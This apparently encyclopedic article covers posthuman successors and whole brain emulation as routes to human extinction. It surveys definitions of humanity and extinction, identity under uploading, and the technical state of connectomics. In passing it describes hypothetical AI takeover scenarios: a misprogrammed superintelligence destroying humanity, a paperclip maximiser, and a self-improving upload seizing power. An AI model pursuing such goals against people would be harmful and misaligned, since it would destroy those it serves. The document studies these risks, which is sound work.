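# Human extinction through posthuman successors and whole brain emulation

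## Posthumans, emulations and existential risk

Human extinction through posthuman successors is a hypothetical scenario in which the human species dies out and is replaced by beings that descend from humans or that humans made by copying their own brains. Unlike most ways a species can end, such as a large enough asteroid impact, it leaves survivors with a human ancestry. For example, a population of software minds copied from human brains could outlast the last biological human and still remember a human childhood. Writers have discussed the prospect since at least the late 1980s and still disagree about whether it is a danger or something to look forward to.

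### Posthumans and successors

A posthuman is a being that is descended or copied from humans but differs radically from present humans in its capacities or nature. The term is standard in transhumanism, a movement whose members want to use technology to overcome human biological limits. *What is Transhumanism?*, the movement's long-running FAQ, defines posthumans as beings whose basic capacities so far exceed ours that they are no longer "unambiguously human by our current standards". Becoming posthuman would take deep changes to brains and bodies, not just a new self-image. Posthumans and ordinary humans could live side by side, and much of the worry is about what would happen if they did.

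The FAQ also counts wholly synthetic artificial intelligences as posthumans, which lumps together a copied person and a machine that engineers built from nothing. A narrower sense keeps them apart. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, used "posthumanity" for a society of highly enhanced beings that "we might one day be able to become". (Bostrom also worked on the FAQ, so the two usages do not belong to rival camps.)

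A successor is any kind of being that takes humanity's place, whatever its origin. An AI trained from scratch could be a successor without being posthuman, and a posthuman who lives among ordinary people without taking their place is not a successor. Replacement means that biological humans cease to exist, through violence, competition or choice, while successors continue. Displacement means that humans lose economic or political power to successors but may survive.

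Posthuman successors could come about in three ways, the most familiar of which is biological enhancement. A family line could edit its embryos for long life and high intelligence, generation after generation, until its members live for centuries and find other people's conversation as uninteresting as adults find a toddler's. The FAQ estimates that inherited genetic changes would take at least forty or fifty years to produce a significant number of enhanced adults, and it predicts that faster methods will arrive first.

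A whole brain emulation, or upload, is software that reproduces a particular brain's function by copying its structure. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) describes a contract lawyer who exists as a computer model of a human brain and goes on practising contract law. Robin Hanson, who had then spent nine years in AI research, compared making such a model to porting software. A programmer who knows the language a program was written in can move it to a new machine without understanding what it does. Similarly, engineers who could model the brain's small parts well enough might copy a whole mind while knowing little about how it thinks.

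Hybrids mix the two. Someone might keep a living brain but move memory, then planning, then most other thinking to connected software, some of it perhaps copied from the brain itself. Such devices alone would not make this person posthuman. Hanson imagined "cyborgs" with biological brains and extensive computer support, and expected them to remain much the same people, with the same motives. The case becomes interesting when the software changes the mind instead of only assisting it.

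Usage varies outside these definitions. *Whole brain emulation*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes emulation as a strategy for creating a kind of artificial intelligence. That is reasonable, since an emulation is a mind that runs on a computer, but it leaves no word for artificial intelligence that people engineer or train rather than copy from a particular brain. This section calls that "synthetic AI". Neuromorphic AI is synthetic AI that borrows mechanisms from brains without reproducing any one person.

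### Extinction and existential catastrophe

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines human extinction as the disappearance of all living members of *Homo sapiens*. An existential catastrophe is the permanent loss of most of humanity's long-term potential, with or without extinction. The idea goes back to Bostrom's paper, which defined an existential risk as one where an adverse outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

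The word "permanently" matters in that definition because it excludes disasters from which humanity could recover. Bostrom's example is a Nazi-style empire that lasts for a decade. It would be horrible, and might be the end of everything for the people it persecuted, but humanity as a whole could recover. If the same regime found a way to make itself irremovable, it would be an existential catastrophe even without human extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a related outcome, permanent disempowerment, in which people may be alive and even materially comfortable but have no realistic way to regain influence over where civilisation goes.

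Humans could also go extinct without an existential catastrophe as Bostrom defines it. His definition concerns intelligent life that began on Earth and does not mention *Homo sapiens*, so a world of thriving uploads and no biological humans might not qualify. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, a hostile essay on transhumanism, treats this as a trick, because people who say they oppose "human extinction" count posthuman descendants as part of humanity and so could watch the species vanish while denying that any extinction had taken place. This is a fair complaint about public slogans but less fair to Bostrom's definition, which is explicit about its subject, although the subtitle of the same paper does refer to "human extinction scenarios".

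### Bostrom's four heads

Bostrom divided existential risks into four categories, with names inspired by T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper".

| Head | What happens | Some of Bostrom's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Bangs | Intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster | Misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, badly programmed superintelligence, an engineered virus |
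| Crunches | Human life goes on but can never develop into posthumanity | Exhausted resources, a stifling world government, technology that stalls |
| Shrieks | Posthumanity arrives but covers only a very narrow band of what is possible and desirable | Takeover by an upload, flawed superintelligence, a repressive global regime |
| Whimpers | A posthuman civilisation evolves until the things we value are gone or nearly gone | Erosion of values by evolution, conquest by aliens |

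Only a bang is extinction in the everyday sense. Bostrom thought crunches much less likely than bangs and gave shrieks a "substantial probability". The paper gives no figure for any single entry. Bostrom's personal view was that it would be misguided to put the overall chance of existential disaster below 25%, but this estimate is not specific to uploads.

The scheme depends on value judgements. In a crunch, humans might survive for as long as any species can, at today's level of technology, yet Bostrom would still call it a disaster because they never became posthuman. Someone who sees nothing to regret in staying human would not count it as one. Shrieks depend just as much on values, because identifying one requires deciding what is "desirable". Bostrom acknowledged this and gave a difficult example, which the paper does not resolve. If a good future must include as many as possible of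 the people alive now, then even a smooth transition to posthumanity in eighty years would be a shriek, because nearly all of those people would have died by then.

Three entries on the list bear directly on successors, and Bostrom kept them apart as early as 2002.

Bostrom lists superintelligence, meaning an intellect far beyond any human's, as both a bang and a shriek. In the bang, its makers mistakenly program it with the wrong goals, and it wipes out humankind in pursuing them. In his example, someone asks it to solve a mathematical problem and it turns the solar system into a calculating device. In the shriek, it takes over and builds a posthuman world shaped by a similar programming mistake.

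Bostrom classed takeover by a "transcending upload" as a shriek because the upload doesn't have to kill anyone. An upload improves its own mind, and each version designs a better one. If the process is sudden enough, a single upload ends up far ahead of everybody else, with the power to stop others from uploading. This can happen without any programming error. Bostrom stipulated that a successful upload keeps the original person's memories, skills, values and consciousness, so a faithful copy of a selfish person would also be selfish, and an engineer who checked it against the original would find no fault. The harm Bostrom described is that one egoist's preferences shape the whole posthuman world.

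In the third entry, the main whimper, the threat comes from evolution, without a villain or a coup. Uploads and machine minds can reproduce almost instantly, so they would evolve much faster than humans. Those that spent some of their resources on play or other unproductive activities would lose out to those that spent everything on production, and the winners might not even be conscious. Bostrom presented the argument as a suggestive narrative in eleven steps and disclaimed any rigorous proof. This entry is the furthest from the usual picture of a machine uprising, a conventional war between humans and robots of roughly human ability. The paper mentions such a war only in a footnote, where its probability is given as extremely small.

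Bostrom's paper lists uploading among the dangers but also presents it as a possibly safer route to superintelligence. The paper recommends developing superintelligence early because it could help with other risks, but adds that it might matter whether we get there through uploading rather than artificial intelligence.

### From mind children to present risk research

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1988) enthusiastically advocated artificial successors to humanity well before they were catalogued as a risk. In *Mind Children*, he described a "postbiological" world inhabited by humanity's artificial offspring. He argued that humans pass on both genes and culture, and that machines hold and maintain more of that culture every year. Once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, culture no longer needs human bodies to carry it. Moravec called this a genetic takeover and wrote of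 a human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny". Truthdig's essay quotes a 1989 article in which Moravec is described as "an author who cheerfully concludes that the human race is in its last century".

The successors Moravec envisioned were chiefly robots, and so mostly not posthumans in the narrow sense, though he seems not to have been much concerned with the distinction. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) predicted robots with general human competence by about 2040. He said that humanity would then have either produced "a worthy successor" or transformed itself into something new, depending on one's point of view. Meanwhile, people would enjoy a long, comfortable retirement funded by taxes on robot companies, and would keep the vote to protect their pensions.

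In a 1994 essay, Hanson asked what would follow if uploads arrived before human-level AI. Anyone could then copy a trained worker as easily as a file. The number of uploads would soar, wages would fall, and selection would favour minds willing to work for very little. Hanson nonetheless expected total wealth to rise, and thought a violent revolt unlikely if uploads lived and traded among ordinary people. Those who declined to be copied in large numbers would leave "a rich but marginalized lineage". In 2002 Bostrom cited the essay when defining an upload, and described a more alarming scenario involving a single runaway mind instead of many uploads competing for work.

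Hanson's premise looks less plausible now than when he proposed it, because machine learning has advanced rapidly while nobody has emulated a human brain. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a collection of expert forecasts, reports the view that emulations, if they ever come, will probably come in the distant future or after artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most tasks. This weakens any scenario that needs uploads to come first, including Bostrom's takeover. Emulation could still matter because, as the same forecasters note, AI could speed up its arrival.

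The subject gets little attention in current risk research. Sienicki and Sienicki organise their analysis around misaligned AI, harmful human use, organisational failure and competitive deployment, none of which starts from a copied or enhanced human. In its profile of emulation, 80,000 Hours does treat it as a problem in its own right. It warns that digital people, who would not age or die, could lock in their values for a very long time, in the worst cases under a stable totalitarian regime. It adds that emulations might be easier to understand than other AI and might keep human motives, which could be good or bad. 80,000 Hours considers it an open question whether anyone should try to bring about emulation, and knew of nobody working on it full time.

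Three basic questions remain open. The first is whether successors would seize power, outcompete biological humans, or be what people chose to become. The second is whether it would count as human extinction if *Homo sapiens* disappeared but its copies or descendants carried on. The third is what separates a catastrophe caused by posthumans from one caused by AI when the mind in charge is software in both cases.

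## When replacement counts as human extinction

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) focused on human extinction rather than the wider class of global catastrophes, partly because they wanted a concrete outcome that most people would agree was important. But in a list of debates they meant to avoid, they admitted that even what counts as human survival is open to dispute. For example, people may disagree about whether humanity is extinct if no biological humans remain but emulations of them continue to operate.

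They left the question open, suspecting that the answer would make little difference to most present-day safety research, though it might matter later. That seems right for their purposes, since an engineer trying to stop an AI system from killing people doesn't need to know whether uploads are human. Leaving the question open is less helpful for posthuman successors, where much of the dispute is about whether those who remain count as human.

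### Three senses of "humanity"

"Humanity" can mean the species *Homo sapiens*, which goes extinct when its last member dies. In the philosophy paper *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns thinks a random person would define the word roughly this way, but she doubts that people would stick to this definition and offers three cases to show why.

Finneron-Burns suspects most people would say that humanity has not survived in three scenarios where *Homo sapiens* does. In "Last Man Standing", a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves and have children but can never rebuild the population. In "The Stupid Virus", an infection destroys everyone's ability to reason, and with it art, science and complex language. In "Hell on Earth", every human lives a wretched life, perhaps under a totalitarian world government. The virus case is the most persuasive. "Hell on Earth" is much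 less persuasive, because the inmates of a labour camp are still considered part of humanity.

"Humanity" can also mean a line of descent. Sauchelli, in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, imagines that environmental damage changes our descendants until biologists rightly call them a new species. They still speak some of our languages, appreciate most of our culture and improve on our technology. It would be odd to say that humanity had died out in this case, so Sauchelli defines a property, H, which belongs to *Homo sapiens* and to any other biological organism "properly related" to it. The relation can include cultural inheritance as well as ancestry. The definition has to include some strange descendants but exclude dangerous AI. It does so by requiring a living organism, which also excludes every emulation.

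The third sense covers any beings with the traits that make humans valuable. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom defined humanity as intelligent life that originated on Earth. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) would include any new kinds of moral agents that humans give rise to. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres 2025) quotes a similar definition by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who count as human any descendants with moral status at least comparable to ours, even non-biological ones. All three definitions also require an origin on Earth or descent from humans, so an intelligent alien species would not qualify. An emulation would qualify under Bostrom's definition, and under the other two if it had the right moral standing.

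Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, argues that which successors should count as human depends on why human survival seems important. He describes a far future with no human organisms but billions of emulated minds, whose psychology and virtual bodies are much like ours. Someone who wants to conserve a valuable thing that already exists will look for similarity to present people, and so might accept these emulations as human but reject a radically alien biological descendant. Someone who cares mainly about the values that govern the future will ask how the successors came to be different, and can accept any degree of difference provided they "become alien for the right reasons".

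Mogensen adds that the choice of definition matters less over short periods, because in the near future the extinction of humanity and the extinction of *Homo sapiens* are likely to coincide on any definition. This supports Critch and Krueger's decision to move on. But the two would no longer be likely to coincide if emulation arrived suddenly and spread fast.

### Terminal, final and normative extinction

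"Extinction" is ambiguous. Torres (2023) distinguishes three senses in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*. Terminal extinction means that *Homo sapiens* disappears forever. Final extinction means that it disappears and leaves no successors. Normative extinction means that there are successors, but they lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness. Torres points out in a later Truthdig essay, *A Tale of Two Extinctions*, that terminal extinction can happen without final extinction, but not the reverse.

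In one of Torres's examples, genetic engineering produces a new species of ageless posthumans within a generation or two, some with brains connected to the internet, and the remaining *Homo sapiens* later die out. This is only terminal extinction. If the successors were instead machines with no capacity for consciousness, anyone who thinks that value requires consciousness would call it normative extinction as well. In another example, which Torres calls a technological case of parricide, a badly designed AI kills everyone in order to make paperclips. This is both terminal and normative extinction, but not final extinction, because the AI is itself a successor.

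The paperclip example shows how little final extinction covers. Any machine that outlives and replaces us prevents it, however pointless the machine's activities. Whether a replacement counts as extinction therefore usually depends on the concept of normative extinction, whose definition doesn't specify which attribute our successors must have. One person may require consciousness, another moral status or a sense of humour, and they can agree that normative extinction would be terrible while disagreeing about whether any given case counts.

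Torres uses these distinctions to sharpen a complaint made in *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*. When transhumanists and longtermists (who give great moral weight to the far future) warn of human extinction, Torres argues, they mean the final and normative kinds, not the terminal one. The 2025 paper makes the point more formally. On a minimal definition, human extinction has occurred if members of humanity existed at one time and none exist at some later time. If we combine this with Bostrom's definition of humanity, a superintelligence that killed everyone on Earth would not have caused human extinction, because it is intelligent and came from Earth, and so counts as humanity. Torres says that the event would be "more like genocide than omnicide" (the killing of everyone).

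The inference is valid, but it doesn't show that Bostrom would find the outcome acceptable, since a planet of paperclips would still be an existential catastrophe. In a published reply, Vilaça (2026) objects that the paper treats two texts by Bostrom as representative of transhumanists. This is a reasonable criticism of sweeping claims about what transhumanists think, but the definitions are useful regardless of who holds which view.

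### Why extinction is a poor definition of catastrophe

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) considers defining an existential catastrophe simply as the extinction of the human species, which would avoid these problems. One fault Greaves finds is that the definition needs to say "premature" extinction. Humanity will go extinct eventually whatever anyone does, if only because of the heat death of the universe, and if people lasted that long, their end would not be a catastrophe in any sense that could guide a decision.

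It also puts too much weight on the species. Greaves gives two reasons why the loss of humans would be worse than the loss of some other animal. Humans have an unusually high capacity for well-being, which she treats as a high degree of sentience, and they have the intelligence that raised living standards and might one day take life beyond Earth. A successor could have both, in which case its takeover "need not be a catastrophe from the impartial point of view", whether it evolved naturally, descended from genetically enhanced humans or began as an AI.

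Greaves then adjusts the definition for location. People might leave an uninhabitable Earth and do well elsewhere, so the definition shouldn't require anyone to remain on the planet. But the survival of unrelated aliens would not make up for losing all life from Earth. The improved definition is the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life.

Even this leaves out disasters that humanity survives but that might be about as bad as extinction, such as permanent totalitarian rule or a nuclear war after which nobody ever rebuilds an advanced civilisation. Greaves therefore defines an existential catastrophe as any event roughly as bad as premature human extinction, or worse. This definition only works if premature extinction is enormously bad, which Greaves assumes for simplicity while noting that several ethical theories cast doubt on it.

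Greaves says in a footnote that even if non-sentient AI took over and humanity died out, this need not be an existential catastrophe, provided the AI went on to create large numbers of other beings with very good lives. This claim depends heavily on taking an "impartial" view. Greaves recognises that people can also have a special concern for humans, and those who do will not find the claim very reassuring.

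### A definition that requires human bodies

Finneron-Burns builds that special concern into the definition. She imagines that everyone uploads into machines that go on making art and scientific discoveries. The uploads live longer than we do, feel no physical pain and have more time for games. If humanity consists only of abilities and achievements, it is thriving in this world, even though no humans are left. She thinks many people would object that what matters is intelligence, culture and flourishing in human bodies, but that they need to explain why the bodies are special.

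Her explanation comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, who distinguished what matters from the point of view of the cosmos from what matters to us. From the cosmic point of view, it would make no difference whether humans or robots wrote the symphonies, but it matters to us because we feel kinship with our own kind. She concludes that humanity is "human bodies with reason, culture, and flourishing". By this definition, humanity ends in all three of her earlier cases and also if uploads replace us, even if they can do everything humans can.

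Sauchelli finds this defence unpersuasive because, even if people care about their kin, a rational choice between policies needs a reason why kinship should matter. Finneron-Burns could reply that nobody asks parents for an ultimate justification for favouring their own children. That seems partly right, but favouring one's children doesn't usually involve redefining a word to exclude other people's children.

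Two other difficulties seem more serious. The definition is unclear about engineered descendants. Finneron-Burns uses "humans" for members of *Homo sapiens* and says that other species should not count as humanity. Yet in a note she presumes that most scholars of existential risk would see nothing particularly bad in our evolving into another species of *Homo*, and she takes this as a sign that people don't really care about the species itself. If they don't, it is hard to see why a new species with recognisably human bodies should not count as humanity.

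Her definition also allows humanity to come back from extinction. Suppose a world government makes everyone miserable for two hundred years and then collapses, and later generations flourish. By her definition, humanity would have died out and returned through the same families, with no gap between generations, though most people would call the period a dark age.

### Five test cases

The five cases below make the definitions easier to compare. Every outcome is permanent, and the engineered descendants are living organisms that have changed too much to count as *Homo sapiens*.

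- *Universal Upload*: everyone freely chooses to upload. The scan destroys the brain, and no biological humans remain.
- *Emulation Massacre*: emulations of some people kill all the biological humans.
- *Outbreeding*: engineered descendants have more children than ordinary people do, generation after generation, until the last ordinary person dies of old age.
- *Descendant Massacre*: the same engineered descendants murder all the ordinary people.
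- *Part by Part*: over several centuries, very long-lived people replace their organs, limbs and finally their brain cells with artificial parts, until nothing biological is left. Nobody dies on an operating table.

The table shows whether humanity has gone extinct in each case.

| Definition | Universal Upload | Emulation Massacre | Outbreeding | Descendant Massacre | Part by Part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
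| Terminal extinction | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, at no clear date |
| Loss of Sauchelli's H | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes, at no clear date |
| Loss of humanity in Finneron-Burns's sense | Yes | Yes | Yes if "human" means *Homo sapiens* | Yes if "human" means *Homo sapiens* | Yes, at no clear date |
| Loss of Bostrom's Earth-originating intelligent life | No | No | No | No | No |
| Loss of Greaves's intelligent, sentient life from Earth | Only if emulations are not sentient | Only if emulations are not sentient | No | No | Only if the artificial people are not sentient |
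| Normative extinction | Depends on the trait chosen | Depends on the trait chosen | Only if engineering removed the trait | Yes if the trait is decency | Depends on the trait chosen |
| Final extinction | No | No | No | No | No |

In each of the five futures, *Homo sapiens* disappears and something else carries on, so by construction they all involve terminal extinction but not final extinction. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about these futures and still disagree about whether humans had gone extinct, because they mean different things by "extinct".

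Outbreeding and Descendant Massacre get the same answers in every row except possibly one, even though Outbreeding involves no violence and Descendant Massacre would be one of the worst crimes ever committed. This is because the definitions mostly describe who exists afterwards, not how the change came about. Someone can therefore say that humanity survived the massacre, because the killers were human enough to count, without excusing the killers.

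The concept of normative extinction could account for the difference if the valued trait is decency, which mass murderers lack. But the killers' great-grandchildren might be decent, as the descendants of conquerors often are. Humanity would then either have come back from extinction or never have been extinct, and neither answer makes decency look like a good test of whether humanity exists.

The strangest pair of verdicts is in the second row. Humanity ends in Universal Upload, even though everyone gets what they chose and the successors remember their earlier lives, but it survives in Descendant Massacre, where the successors are the killers. These verdicts are correct if H is only a classification of organisms, but they look wrong if we also want to use the definition to decide what to fear.

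Universal Upload and Emulation Massacre divide the definitions in another way. Those that require a body or a living organism say yes to both, Bostrom's says no to both, and Greaves's waits on whether emulations are sentient, which nobody knows. (Greaves offers hers as the best version of an approach that she then finds too narrow, so the row shouldn't be taken for her considered view of existential catastrophe.)

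Biologists date an extinction to the death of the last individual, but in Part by Part the individuals stay alive and at some point stop being *Homo sapiens*. A person with one artificial kidney is human, while a person with no biological parts is not an organism of any species. The definitions that count this as extinction have to date it somewhere between these two stages, and any particular date would be arbitrary.

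### Do the people who upload survive?

None of these definitions settles how many people die in Universal Upload, because a group can outlive all its members, as humanity has outlived everyone alive in 1800, and a species can end without anyone dying early, as in Outbreeding. The number of deaths depends on whether the person who is scanned is the same person who wakes up in the computer.

Sauchelli compares two theories of what we are. On the psychological approach, we are minds or selves, and a person persists through connections between mental states such as memories, intentions and character traits. These connections, which philosophers call psychological continuity, can overlap. A woman of eighty who has forgotten her fifth birthday may remember being forty, and at forty she may have remembered it.

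Thought experiments about brain transplants seem to support the approach. Many people think that if a surgeon moved someone's brain into another body, and the person's memories and character went with it, the person would have changed bodies. An organism might also outlast its mind, if machines kept the body alive after it had permanently lost all memory and experience.

Animalism holds that each of us is a human organism. An organism can replace most of its matter over a lifetime and persist, as long as enough of its internal organisation continues. An emulation has no metabolism, so it does not continue the organism. To an animalist, then, a brain scan is only a detailed likeness of the person, and if scanning destroys the organism, the person dies.

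The psychological approach doesn't always imply that people survive uploading, because its versions disagree about how mental states have to be connected. Some require only a causal chain, which a scan plausibly provides, since the emulation has its memories because the original person had them. Others require the states to occur in the same brain, and on those versions, as on animalism, a person can't survive uploading. Survival also depends on whether a computer can have the relevant mental states. If they can only occur in living tissue, the person doesn't survive on any version.

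### Replacing one neuron at a time

Defenders of uploading often argue that a person could survive it if the brain were replaced gradually. In Moravec's *Mind Children*, a robot surgeon transfers a patient's brain into a computer layer by layer while the patient is awake. The argument is clearer if the surgeon replaces one neuron at a time.

Suppose a surgeon replaces one neuron with a device that responds to every input exactly as the neuron did. The patient must survive this, since people lose neurons all the time. The same is true of each later replacement. If she survives each one, she survives them all and ends up with an entirely artificial brain. If she can survive the procedure over ten years, it is hard to see why she couldn't survive it in an afternoon. And if an afternoon is slow enough, it seems she could also survive an instant replacement, which is more or less what a scan is.

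The argument has force, but it has the same form as the ancient puzzle about the heap. Taking one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, yet taking grain after grain eventually leaves no heap. Similarly, the patient might cease to exist partway through the operation even if no single neuron's replacement is fatal.

The surgeon also cannot check by asking the patient. The devices respond exactly as the neurons did, so the patient will say she feels fine whether or not she is still there.

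Someone could also accept the slow procedure but reject the scan. During gradual replacement, the patient's thinking never stops, and at every moment there is only one candidate for being her. A scan that destroys the brain interrupts her thinking, which then restarts elsewhere. If survival requires an uninterrupted process, everyone might survive Part by Part while nobody survived Universal Upload, even if the resulting minds were identical.

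Gradual replacement is awkward for animalists too. Sauchelli imagines that a sudden environmental disaster forces people to gradually replace their bodies with non-biological material, leaving only the upper parts of their brains or their nervous systems. They keep their minds and might return to biological bodies later. Animalists would have to say that these people had gone extinct, because the organism's internal organisation had changed too much. This applies even to animalists who accept H and so count descendant species as some of us. Sauchelli suspects that many people who worry about existential risk would disagree, and suggests that a psychological theory would suit them better.

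### The duplication objection

The most serious problem for psychological continuity is that software can be copied. Suppose a technician scans Anna and starts two emulations, one in Oslo and one in Lima. Both remember her childhood, and both are psychologically continuous with her to the same degree. If continuity were enough for identity, Anna would be both emulations. But the emulations are plainly two people, and they can't both be identical to Anna without being identical to each other.

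So continuity alone can't be enough. We could add that the continuity must not branch, so that Anna survives as an emulation only if there is exactly one. This avoids the contradiction, but it makes her survival depend on events that have nothing to do with her. If the emulation in Oslo is Anna and a technician in Lima then starts a second one, she would seem to die at that moment, although nothing has changed in Oslo. The problem is worse if the scan leaves the original alive, because biological Anna would presumably not agree to be killed on the grounds that she survives as the emulation.

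In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit drew a different conclusion. If Anna would have survived as a single emulation, it is hard to see how having two could be as bad as death, because each has everything the single one would have had. Parfit therefore argued that psychological continuity and connectedness are what matter in survival, rather than identity, and a person can have these with more than one future being. On this view, the question "Which one is Anna?" may have no useful answer, and she has no reason to dread the procedure.

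Animalists use the same example against uploading in general. They argue that Anna cannot be two people in two places, so both emulations must be copies. The one in Oslo would be no different if the one in Lima had never existed, so it would still be a copy. The same must then be true of any emulation, including one that nobody ever duplicated. A defender of the no-branching rule will reply that the absence of a second emulation does make a difference. That reply is consistent, but it is uncomfortable to rely on when deciding whether to be uploaded.

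If survival requires that there be no second copy, duplication would be a practical problem in the economy Hanson described, where employers copy trained workers. People who had safely uploaded might all die, unnoticed, when their employers began to duplicate them.

### Mass survival or mass death

Suppose eight billion people go through Universal Upload. If a causal chain of mental states is enough for survival, and each person has a single emulation, nobody has died, but this is still terminal extinction because *Homo sapiens* has disappeared. If animalism is true, the procedure killed eight billion people and produced eight billion new beings with false beliefs about their own past. Nobody murdered the original people, but their consent was badly flawed, because they agreed to go on living in another form and instead died. For Parfit, everyone has kept what matters in survival, so the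 number of deaths is not important.

Animalism doesn't by itself settle whether humanity has ended. An animalist who accepts Bostrom's definition could say that eight billion people died but that humanity continues in the emulations, just as it continues through new people after ordinary deaths. Sauchelli would reject this view, on the natural but optional assumption that "humanity" and "us" refer to the same entities. Under that assumption, if we are organisms, a computer program can't be part of humanity, even as a new member.

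Transhumanists who expect to survive as software can't consistently define the victims of existential risk as living organisms, because their own successful upload would then count as part of an extinction. The psychological approach to survival also introduces new dangers. If memory is essential to our survival, an event that interrupted everyone's memories at once could destroy all of us while leaving eight billion healthy bodies.

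Reports from the first people to upload would not settle whether a person survives the procedure. A faithful emulation of someone who expected to survive will report that it worked, even if the original person died during the scan.

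## How a brain would be emulated, and how far the work has come

Nobody has scanned a human brain in nearly enough detail to emulate it. The standard plan for brain emulation is Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), which came out of a workshop in Oxford and deliberately left aside questions of identity and ethics. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews progress in five species, from a worm to humans.

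Both works distinguish emulation from simulation. A simulation reproduces what a system does, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of that behavior. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. It may write convincingly in that person's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent one. An emulation would find the memory or report that there wasn't one.

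### From a dead brain to a running program

Sandberg and Bostrom divide brain emulation into scanning, translation and simulation. Scanning destroys the brain. Technicians pump chemicals through it to hold its structure in place, cut it into sections a few tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre) and image every section with an electron microscope. The sections must be this thin because the finest nerve fibres are only about 50 nanometres across. Sandberg and Bostrom thought scanning a living brain would be much harder, so the destructive scan in Universal Upload is realistic.

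Translation turns the images into a model. Software lines them up, follows each neuron from one section to the next and finds the synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another. The result is a connectome, a complete wiring diagram. A fibre one millimetre long crosses 50,000 sections, each 20 nanometres thick, and a single tracing error can split it in two or join it to its neighbour. The second, harder half of translation is to work out whether each cell and synapse excites or inhibits, how strongly and how fast, and how experience changes it.

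The last stage is to run the model with a simulated or robotic body and some surroundings. Sandberg and Bostrom thought the body and surroundings would be fairly easy to provide. They estimated that simulating a full body would take about a hundred trillion operations per second, and convincing surroundings for all the senses several hundred trillion, far less than simulating the brain itself. They expected that a newly started emulation might need time to learn to use its body.

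As Hanson's comparison with porting software suggested, emulating a brain does not require understanding how it thinks. It does require what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning a level of detail below which the particulars stop mattering. A programmer can emulate an old computer by copying its bits and ignoring its electrons, because the electrons affect the computation only through the bits. Turbulent water has no such level, so predicting its flow requires including the small eddies. If brains also lack such a level, emulation may be impossible. Sandberg and Bostrom treat whether brains have one as an open scientific question.

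### How much detail, and how much computing

The roadmap lists eleven possible levels of detail, from abstract modules to quantum states. The table gives five of them, with the roadmap's estimates for running one human brain in real time. The years show when $1 million would buy enough processing power, first on the trend for supercomputers and then on the slower trend for ordinary computers.

| Level | What the model tracks | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second | Year |
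|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population network | Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10¹⁵ | 2008 or 2023 |
| Spiking network | Each neuron's firing and each synapse's state | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ | 2019 or 2042 |
| Electrophysiology | Also voltages and ion channels in each part of a neuron | 10,000 | 10²² | 2033 or 2068 |
| Metabolome | Also concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters | 1 million | 10²⁵ | 2044 or 2087 |
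| Single molecules | The position and motion of every molecule | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ | 2111 or 2201 |

In an informal poll, most of the workshop's participants favoured something between a spiking network and the metabolome. That sounds like agreement, but the two ends of the range differ by a factor of ten million in processing power. (The inputs listed for a spiking network actually multiply to 10¹⁹, but a factor of ten hardly matters here.)

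Existing hardware is more or less sufficient for the least computationally demanding kinds of emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a "Digital Twin Brain" in which Lu and colleagues simulated 86 billion simple neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on about 14,000 graphics processors, running between 65 and 119 times slower than real time. However, the model does not reproduce any particular person's brain. Its connections came from medical scans that lump together everything in a block three millimetres wide, and it has far fewer synapses than the about 164 trillion in the neocortex alone.

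The detail required also depends on what the emulation is for. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an emulation that behaves like a typical human from one that is recognisably a particular individual, and they list the ability to do a human job as another criterion. Bostrom's scenario in which an egoist takes over the world requires a faithful copy of one person. Hanson's emulation economy could work with less exact copies, because an emulated lawyer with garbled childhood memories could still draft contracts competently.

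### What researchers have mapped

The first connectome was of *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long. It appeared in 1986 after fifteen years of mostly manual tracing. In 2024, the FlyWire project published the connectome of a whole adult fruit fly brain after 33 person-years of proofreading. Zanichelli and colleagues give the counts for both connectomes and for two samples of mammalian brain.

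| Brain or sample | Neurons | Synapses | State | Neurons in a human brain for each one here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 300 | About 5,000 | Complete | 290 million |
| Adult fruit fly | 140,000 | Over 50 million | Complete and proofread | 610,000 |
| Mouse cortex, 1 mm³ | 120,000 | 523 million | About 1,700 neurons proofread | 720,000 |
| Human cortex, 1 mm³ | 16,000 | 150 million | 104 neurons proofread at release | 5.4 million |
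| Whole mouse | 70 million | No count | Not mapped | 1,200 |
| Whole human | 86 billion | 100 to 1,000 trillion | Not mapped | 1 |

The mouse sample comes from MICrONS, a consortium that published its results in 2025. The sample has slightly fewer neurons than a fly but about ten times as many synapses. It is valuable mainly because the researchers recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in the same animal before slicing its brain. Datasets that combine wiring and activity from one individual are extremely rare.

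The fly's brain was mapped 38 years after the worm's nervous system and has 470 times as many neurons. A mouse has 500 times as many neurons as a fly, and a human has 1,200 times as many as a mouse. These ratios understate the work remaining, because microscopes have to image the whole volume of the brain, and human neurons are large and spread out. A fly's brain occupies about 0.04 cubic millimetres and a human brain about 1.2 million, so the human brain has around 30 million times the volume.

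### What happens when someone runs the fly's wiring

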